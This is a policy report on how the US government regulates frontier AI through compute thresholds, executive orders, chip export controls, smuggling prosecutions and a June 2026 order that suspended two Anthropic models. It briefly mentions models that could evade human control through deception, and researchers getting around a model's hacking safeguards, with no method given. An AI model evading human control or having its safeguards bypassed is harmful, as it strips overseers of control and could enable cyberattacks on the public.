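# How the United States government can regulate frontier AI: export controls, pre-release review and other federal powers

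## What the government can act on, and where its powers come from

The United States has no general law on advanced artificial intelligence, and no federal statute requires a company to get approval or pass a test before it trains or releases a powerful AI model. The federal government still acts on such models through export law, presidential orders, government purchasing, powers that Congress gave agencies for other purposes, and agreements with the companies. Most of this activity concerns frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, though each law or order defines the category differently. The best known come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In June 2026 the government issued an export order against two Anthropic models and set up a voluntary review of new models, and in September President Donald Trump signed an accord with six companies.

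### From chips to users

To train a frontier model, a developer buys or rents specialised chips, often tens of thousands of them, and links them in a data centre to form a cluster. Because chips are physical goods from a small number of manufacturers, a government can track them, block their export, or make their owners disclose where they are. Renting is harder to police because a foreign developer can train a model on American chips over the internet without importing any. President Joe Biden tried to cover both owned and rented chips in Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023). He directed the Commerce Department to make owners of very large clusters report their location and capacity, and to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained certain large models.

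During training, software processes trillions of words of text and other data and adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights or parameters, to improve its predictions. At this stage a government could ask for notice of a planned training run, demand proof that the developer can protect the weights from theft, or forbid runs above a certain size. The finished weights are files, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer's help. If someone steals a copy, the developer permanently loses control of it, and the government mostly does too.

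A developer's engineers can use a model for coding or AI research long before the public sees it, and some models never leave the company. The law can easily miss this stage, known as internal deployment. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), companies may let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before the companies share them with selected outside organisations. Because this review is tied to outside sharing, it never begins for a model that is only used internally. To oversee such a model, a government would need to place inspectors inside the company or require the company to report how it uses its own models.

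Developers release models in two main ways. With an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Neither the developer nor the government can recall them afterwards, so any control has to come before release. With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on its own or rented servers, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can then log requests, refuse some of them, block particular countries or withdraw the model. A government can order it to do any of these things, which made the June 2026 order to Anthropic workable.

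Finally, the government can act on the user's conduct. Someone who breaks into a computer with an AI model's help commits the same crime as someone who does it by hand. In the June order, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize such cases under existing computer crime and fraud statutes. Prosecution has the advantage of requiring no theory about models, but it comes after the damage, and only when investigators can find the culprit.

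### Compute thresholds

Government controls on chips and training apply before anyone can test what the model will be able to do, so they must use a quantity the developer knows in advance. The usual choice is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for this measure on the grounds that developers have reached higher capabilities through ever larger training runs, and that more capable models carry higher risks because people can misuse them (for automated hacking, say) and come to rely on them more heavily.

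A compute threshold is a legal line at some number of operations. Biden's order set one at 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros, with a much lower line of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The research group Epoch AI explains in *Estimation* how to work out where a model falls. For a language model that sees its training data once, the rule of thumb is:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

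A token is a fragment of text, usually a little shorter than a word. The six comes from counting. To process one token, the model performs one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two operations. The software then makes a backward pass to work out how each weight should change, and this costs about twice as much, or four more. Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens:

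6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.9 × 10^25

Training this model takes just under the threshold of 10^26 operations, and another trillion tokens would put it over. Many models use only some of their parameters for any given token (a design called a mixture of experts), and only those parameters count toward the total. If the same model used 50 billion parameters per token, its training would take about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold.

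One can also estimate the total number of operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reach in practice, typically 30 to 50 per cent. Biden set his threshold for clusters at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre. A cluster of that size would reach his threshold for models, 10^26 operations, in about 12 days at peak speed, or about 23 to 39 days at realistic rates.

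A developer can easily calculate how much computing power it used to train a model, but outsiders have difficulty estimating it. Even Epoch AI's most confident estimates could be off by a factor of three either way, and its figure for OpenAI's GPT-4, which rests on second-hand reporting, could be off by a factor of about 31. To enforce a threshold, a government therefore needs the developer's own count or the right to audit it. It also has to specify whether the total includes any further training of a finished model for particular tasks, which is common and which Biden's order didn't address.

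A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. The paper also considers a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far, which would keep the regulated group closer to the frontier. But a model could then drop out of the group because a rival trained a bigger one, even though the model is no less dangerous than before.

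Trump's order uses a classified test of hacking ability instead of compute. The test comes closer to measuring what officials worry about, but it can be run only on a model that already exists, and only if the developer is willing to hand it over.

### Five sources of federal power

A statute is the firmest basis for any of these controls, since Congress can tell companies what they must do and set penalties. Export controls, for example, are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Congress usually leaves an agency to set the details by rule. An agency rule binds companies much as a statute does, but it must stay within the authority the statute grants, and companies can challenge it in court.

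An executive order is a written directive from the President, mostly to officials. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide for members of Congress, explains that an order has legal force only if it rests on the President's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. In the leading case, from the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike from halting production. The Supreme Court struck the order down because no statute or constitutional provision authorised it. The Court held that issuing such an order amounted to making law, which is a power of Congress.

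Courts now mostly follow Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case. Jackson wrote that presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorised the act and weakest when the act goes against Congress's will. He called the area in between, where Congress has been silent, a "zone of twilight". An order that simply told AI companies to obtain a licence before training a model would have no statutory basis, and the president's powers to command the armed forces and conduct diplomacy would not obviously authorise it either. This is why Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defence, to require companies to report on their training runs. Trump named no particular statute in Executive Order 14409 and did not need one, because the order instructs agencies and leaves companies free not to take part. Under one clause, nothing in the order's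 section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The government can also use contracts to obtain what it has no power to order. It can write conditions into a purchase, and a company that dislikes them can decline the sale, though refusing has consequences. The Washington Examiner reported in *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* that seven firms, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had signed agreements with the Pentagon on the use of their models. Anthropic had resisted demands to loosen its safeguards on military use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and the two sides went to court.

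Finally, companies make promises that no law requires. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government assess early versions of their models before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The September accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, is also voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Outsiders can't easily judge how voluntary such promises are in practice. TechTarget doubted that pre-release review would be optional for firms that sell to federal agencies or hope to. The companies had also just seen the government make a competitor suspend a product. Such pressure can work faster than a rule, but a court could not enforce the promise if a company later backed out.

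### Old statutes in court

With no AI statute to apply, agencies are tempted to read older laws broadly. Until 2024, a doctrine named after the 1984 case *Chevron* made this much easier. A judge first asked whether Congress had settled the precise question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency that administered it, even if the judge would have read it differently.

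The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended Chevron deference, so courts must now decide for themselves what a statute means. Suppose an agency with power over "unfair" business practices ruled that releasing an untested AI model is unfair. Before the decision, the agency only had to show that the statute was ambiguous and its reading reasonable. Now it has to persuade a judge that its reading is the best one. Amon (2024), in *The End of Chevron Deference Risks Stifling AI Regulation*, expected more lawsuits against agencies with broadly worded powers, and more judges working through highly technical questions.

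The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) describes limits to this change. Judges may still give weight to an agency's view. Where Congress has expressly left a matter to an agency's discretion, they check only that the agency stayed within the bounds of that discretion and reasoned properly. The *Loper Bright* decision also rests only on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies act and how courts review them, so it governs only cases under that Act. An AI bill meant to give an agency discretion should therefore say so explicitly.

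Presidents face a similar problem with emergency powers. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that a 1977 law on foreign economic emergencies does not let the President impose tariffs, although it lets him "regulate" imports. Three of the six relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress for actions of extraordinary economic or political significance. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) points out that the major questions reasoning is therefore not binding. The 1977 law does expressly let a President "prohibit" dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest, once he has declared an emergency over a threat from abroad. A ban on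 some foreign dealings in AI models would therefore have a firmer legal basis under this law than the tariffs had, but a licensing scheme for purely domestic training would not.

### The agencies

Seven federal bodies recur in what follows.

- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department, runs export controls.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in Commerce, tests AI models and works with their developers.
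- The National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals-intelligence service, decides which models cross the classified hacking threshold.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps to defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure.
- The Treasury leads a clearinghouse, created under the June 2026 order, for finding and fixing software flaws.
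- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer-protection and competition law.
- The Director of National Intelligence heads the US intelligence community.

### From Biden's order to Trump's

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It imposed reporting duties on companies developing what it called dual-use foundation models, meaning broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were models that could help non-experts with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful automated hacking, or evade human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests, but they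 did not need permission to proceed.

Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. He did not need a vote in Congress, because a president can generally revoke a predecessor's orders. For more than a year the new administration took a hands-off approach to frontier models. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order Trump issued in December 2025 and published in the Federal Register, tied American security to "dominance" in AI.

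In spring 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company considered it too dangerous for public release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, traced an earlier draft order on AI safety partly to Mythos. Trump backed away from that draft but signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Cameron called it a fundamental shift. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead saw it as continuing a federal preference for voluntary testing and existing powers, with the emphasis moving from AI safety to security. The second reading fits the law better. Biden had required reports on a wide range of dangers, whereas Trump invited companies to submit models for testing on only one of them. But the administration had become more interested in seeing models before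 the public does, and more willing to step in when it objected to what it found, as it did with Anthropic that June.

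## Export controls on AI chips

The federal government's clearest legal power over AI is its control of chip exports. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) list sensitive goods and require a licence to export them. Wilful violators face up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also act quickly because the Act exempts it from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and take comments before a rule takes effect. Since October 2022, BIS has used these powers to limit China's access to the chips that train and run frontier models, though it has changed which chips and buyers it blocks several times.

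### How a chip control works

The detailed rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which exporters work through in steps, starting with the product. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists controlled goods by Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips come under ECCN 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090. Some of these products fall under other entries because they have a second function, such as encryption, so BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added a ".z" paragraph to nine such entries to keep them under the chip rules.

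The exporter then checks the destination and the buyer. BIS sorts countries into groups, and group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Exporting advanced chips to D:5 countries or Macau requires a licence, as does exporting them to most countries in groups D:1 and D:4, which include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The buyer's ownership also matters, so a sale to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company needs a licence just as a sale to its parent would.

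An exporter that needs a licence applies to BIS, which consults other agencies. The chance of approval depends on the review policy for that kind of sale. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses unless the exporter shows exceptional reasons. Under "case-by-case" review, it weighs each application on its facts. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the list of controlled chips.

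End-use rules also require a licence when the exporter knows that the product will serve a forbidden purpose, such as a weapons programme, even if exporting it to the destination country would not otherwise require one. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking how the product will be used.

Most advanced AI chips never pass through the United States, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. BIS regulates them through the foreign direct product rule. A chip made abroad is subject to American export law if it meets the performance thresholds and its maker used certain American software or technology, or a factory with equipment derived from them. Practically every advanced chip factory relies on such tools. A Taiwanese company that ships a chip from Taiwan to Shanghai may therefore need permission from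 the US government.

Customers can also lie to chip factories about what a design is for. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires chip factories and packaging firms to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. They can overcome the presumption in several ways, for instance if BIS has approved the chip's designer. In April 2026, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave designers until the end of the year to apply for approval.

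### The performance formula

To decide which chips are advanced enough to control, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number in a calculation. A chip usually works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so multiplying speed by bit length gives roughly the same result for both, and a manufacturer gains nothing by choosing which speed to quote. If the results differ, the regulation uses the highest. Like manufacturers, it counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. It disregards the doubled speeds that manufacturers advertise for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero.

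Nvidia's H100, for years the standard chip for training frontier models, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

989 × 16 = 15,824

Paragraph .a of ECCN 3A090 covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, so the H100 is more than three times over the line. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

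148 × 16 = 2,368

Designers could get around a limit on TPP alone by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones and wiring them together. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls under paragraph .a if its density is at least 5.92. Paragraph .b covers weaker chips, including those with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has an area of about 814 square millimetres and a density of 2.9. Its TPP is just under 2,400 and its density is just under 3.2, so it meets neither of these tests.

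| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

The last column shows memory bandwidth, which the formula leaves out. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to generate each new piece of text, so its speed often depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's TPP but more bandwidth, which makes it good for running a large model even though it is poor for training one.

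### From the first rule to the Diffusion Rule

The original rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), combined the 4,800 threshold with a limit on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower connections, and sold it legally in China. The 2023 rule dropped the connection-speed limit, which brought the H800 under control, and added the density test. It also extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. In December 2024 BIS added entries for high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

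These rules did not require a licence for most countries, so a company in one of them could buy large numbers of chips, then smuggle them into China or rent them to Chinese customers. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security responded with a worldwide licence requirement, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, that sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies would have been able to buy chips almost freely, and arms-embargoed countries would have remained shut out. Most other countries would each have had a cap of 790 million TPP in total through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with ways for trusted companies to buy more. The rule also put the weights of some advanced models under export control for the first time.

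Chip companies and foreign governments protested the rule. In May 2025, days before most of its requirements would have taken effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. BIS didn't formally remove the rule from the regulations until November 2026, and by then the leftover text had caused other problems.

### Selling the H20 and H200 to China

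The administration tightened the rule for China while it was abandoning the worldwide one. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia by private letter that the H20 now needed a licence, although the chip was below the published limits. BIS reversed itself that summer, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from sales to China of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20.

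On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far stronger chip, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, as JD Supra recounts. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and ECRA bars the government from charging for licence applications, so the administration instead imposed a 25 per cent import tariff under Section 232, a trade law on national security. The chips come from Taiwan and would enter the United States on their way to China, so the government could collect the tariff when they arrived.

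The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. As the table shows, the H200 and the MI325X qualify, the latter only just, and Nvidia's newer B200 does not. An applicant has to meet a series of conditions:

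- American customers must not face delays, and production for China must not take up factory capacity needed for them.
- Shipments to China and Macau, measured in TPP, must not exceed 50 per cent of what US customers have received of the same product.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment.
- The buyer must screen its customers and keep military and blacklisted users from reaching the chips, including over the internet.
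- The applicant must list any remote users from China and seven other places, such as Russia and Iran.

The volume condition is generous. If American customers had received 600,000 H200s, China could buy 300,000, six times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed Poland or India. Oddly, BIS reviews an H200 case by case if it ships from the United States to a company in Shanghai, but presumes denial if it ships directly from Taiwan or goes to the same company's data centre in Malaysia. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes the different treatment of shipments from the United States and Taiwan. That difference makes sense as a way to secure the testing and the tariff, but it has little to do with how a Chinese company might use the chip.

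Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). But permitting sales does not guarantee that Chinese customers will buy. On the day BIS posted the rule, Roy (2026) noted that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had described China as "rejecting" the H200.

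### Chinese companies abroad and rented chips

The 2023 rule required a licence for sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule moved that requirement into its own worldwide licensing section. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters could reasonably ask whether the older requirement had lapsed too for those chips.

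On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement had applied throughout because it was older than the Diffusion Rule. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese companies might have bought Nvidia's newest chips without licences during an 18-month gap, though Trump officials disputed that any gap had existed. The 18-month figure is doubtful, since only about a year had passed since the May 2025 announcement. BIS has a fair legal argument, but it concedes in the guidance that exporters had been asking about the requirement. It also allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using chips they already had until further notice.

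These controls did not cover renting. An independent company in Singapore could lawfully buy chips and rent them to a Chinese developer, because no chip went to China or to a Chinese owner. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reported in August that officials were preparing a rule against this. BIS released the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in mid-November, and it took effect on 19 November. The text refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", following an executive order that renamed it. Unusually, BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with the drafting.

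BIS controls the rental by controlling the chip. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips will go into a foreign data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another D:5 country. If a data centre takes on such customers later, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence of its own. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, counted across one data centre or several that are linked to work as a unit. In H100s:

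12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

That is small for frontier training. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Each has the same TPP as an H100, so the cluster came to about 32 million TPP, nearly three times the threshold. A developer could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres, but it would struggle to train a single large model across them. Running a finished model for customers is much easier to split between data centres.

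The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. Operators that already supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews applications case by case, so the rule isn't a ban. It doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because a chip rented there never leaves the country and there is no export to license. For those data centres, the government would have to rely on the cloud companies to check their customers.

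The November rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion to China. American-owned buyers are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule leaves factories fewer ways to clear chips from designers in restricted countries. It removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

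Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rental arrangements "contestable", so companies may resist penalties for past deals. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Any of these rules can fail if someone lies about where the chips are going. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little outsiders know about the trade. Court cases give firmer but partial evidence. On the day Trump announced the H200 policy, prosecutors unsealed a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.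 A Texas company and its owner had already pleaded guilty in the case.

A much larger case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, and the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). On 8 December 2026 the department announced charges against Shuwei Shao, whom prosecutors describe as the head of a Chinese electronics company with ties to Megaspeed and the Chinese military. They allege that Shao and others conspired to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China. According to ChinaTechNews' *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026), prosecutors also allege that Shao used his companies to hide that he was ordering for Megaspeed and for customers in China, and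 that the group showed inspectors non-working "dummy" servers after the real ones had left for China. The indictment also names Yih-Shyan Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang as defendants. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

The case reached Congress through Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. On 1 December, members of two House committees questioned him in private for 12 hours. Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026) reported that he did not believe she was a spy. CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* (2026) reported that he also denied giving her confidential information. Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*, reported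 his position that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. A week later, prosecutors alleged that it had.

Two days after the House interview, Huang testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows unusual agreement between the parties. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, wanted to know who had known what, and told Nvidia to preserve its records. He cited reports of smuggling, and of Chinese developers renting American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of lying to the public and investors about sales to China, and asked why the government had allowed those sales. The committee had made no findings on the senators' accusations.

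The scandal also seems to have influenced policy. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's view that the November rule was the latest sign of that influence. But officials had been working on the rule since at least August, so the scandal may have affected its timing or severity more than the basic idea.

### Bills on chip location and remote access

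The alleged dummy servers point to a weakness in physical inspections. Counting servers does little to confirm that the chips inside are real, and it cannot show where they will go later. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before they are exported. It would also require exporters to tell BIS when they learn that a chip has been diverted.

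One way to verify location uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. The server measures how long the exchange took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, and a replica without the chip's key couldn't answer. However, an owner can disconnect a chip from the network, so a missing reply doesn't prove that the chip was smuggled. A skilled attacker might also extract the key. Nvidia has opposed building kill switches and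 back doors into chips because hackers could exploit them. A location check needs neither, although its software would still have to be secure.

Location checks would not stop anyone from renting a chip remotely, since the chip stays where it should be. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would amend ECRA so that BIS could control remote access to chips as it controls their export. The November rule does part of this under existing law, but only where there is an export or transfer of hardware to regulate. The bill would give BIS direct authority over the rental service, which would strengthen its position in disputes over old rental contracts and could let it cover data centres in the United States.

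### Effects on China

China has much less computing power than the United States for training and running AI. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity but is short of chips. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

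The comparison covers two sites, so it does not give the ratio between the two countries. It also can't separate the effect of chip controls from that of the controls on chipmaking equipment and memory, which limit Huawei's production. The two kinds of control work together, because a ban on buying foreign chips matters most when the buyer can't make its own. Smuggled and rented chips reduce the effect. Yang (2026) found in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that even institutions under specific American restrictions had obtained Nvidia hardware. Chinese developers can also make up for some of the shortage by training on the outputs of American models.

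Supporters of strict controls see the gap as a lead worth protecting. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). In the same article, Huang argues that restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market, while licensed sales preserve American influence. On this view, every Chinese developer who cannot use Nvidia chips helps fund Huawei's next chip and writes software for it. DeepSeek's use of Huawei hardware partly supports this argument. TechNode reported in December 2026, in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. Running a model on new hardware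 is easier than training one on it, but this is commercial use, and DeepSeek's published code makes the switch easier for others.

The disagreement is largely about what limits Huawei. If it lacks customers, American sales would slow it down by taking business away. But if it can't make enough chips, it will sell everything it produces anyway, and each H200 sold to China adds to the country's total supply. Epoch AI's account of Huawei's low output supports the second view for now. So does China's reported reluctance to buy the H200, which suggests that Beijing will protect Huawei's market whether or not Washington does. Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period, because guaranteed sales can pay for new factories and better software. The controls probably slow Chinese developers today while giving China more reason to build an industry that American export law can't reach.

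## Export controls on models and on access to them

Chip controls limit what a developer can train in future, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export law to finished models that people were already using. It told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, and within hours the company switched them off for everyone. The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The order lasted 18 days, and it's doubtful that the law allowed it.

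### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two use the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported.

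Within three days, officials learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass opened the way to a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the weakness narrow and the results minor. It later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could match the most serious result in Amazon's report.

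Anthropic received Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes him as writing, "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license." The requirement applied to any export or transfer of the two models to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited a risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models but gave no details. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

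Under the directive, Americans could keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that a narrow weakness was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. It argued that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute set out a fair and transparent process.

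More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Allied governments had lost access too, and Trump refused British Prime Minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. Some observers suspected the government held a grudge against Anthropic, because the Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply chain risk and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar hacking abilities.

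On 26 June, after two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The annex listed roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Quartz (2026). Fable 5 stayed under control, so for a few days only Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, was back in use. This made some sense, because Commerce could vet 100 organisations but would have to rely on safeguards to control what the general public did with Fable 5.

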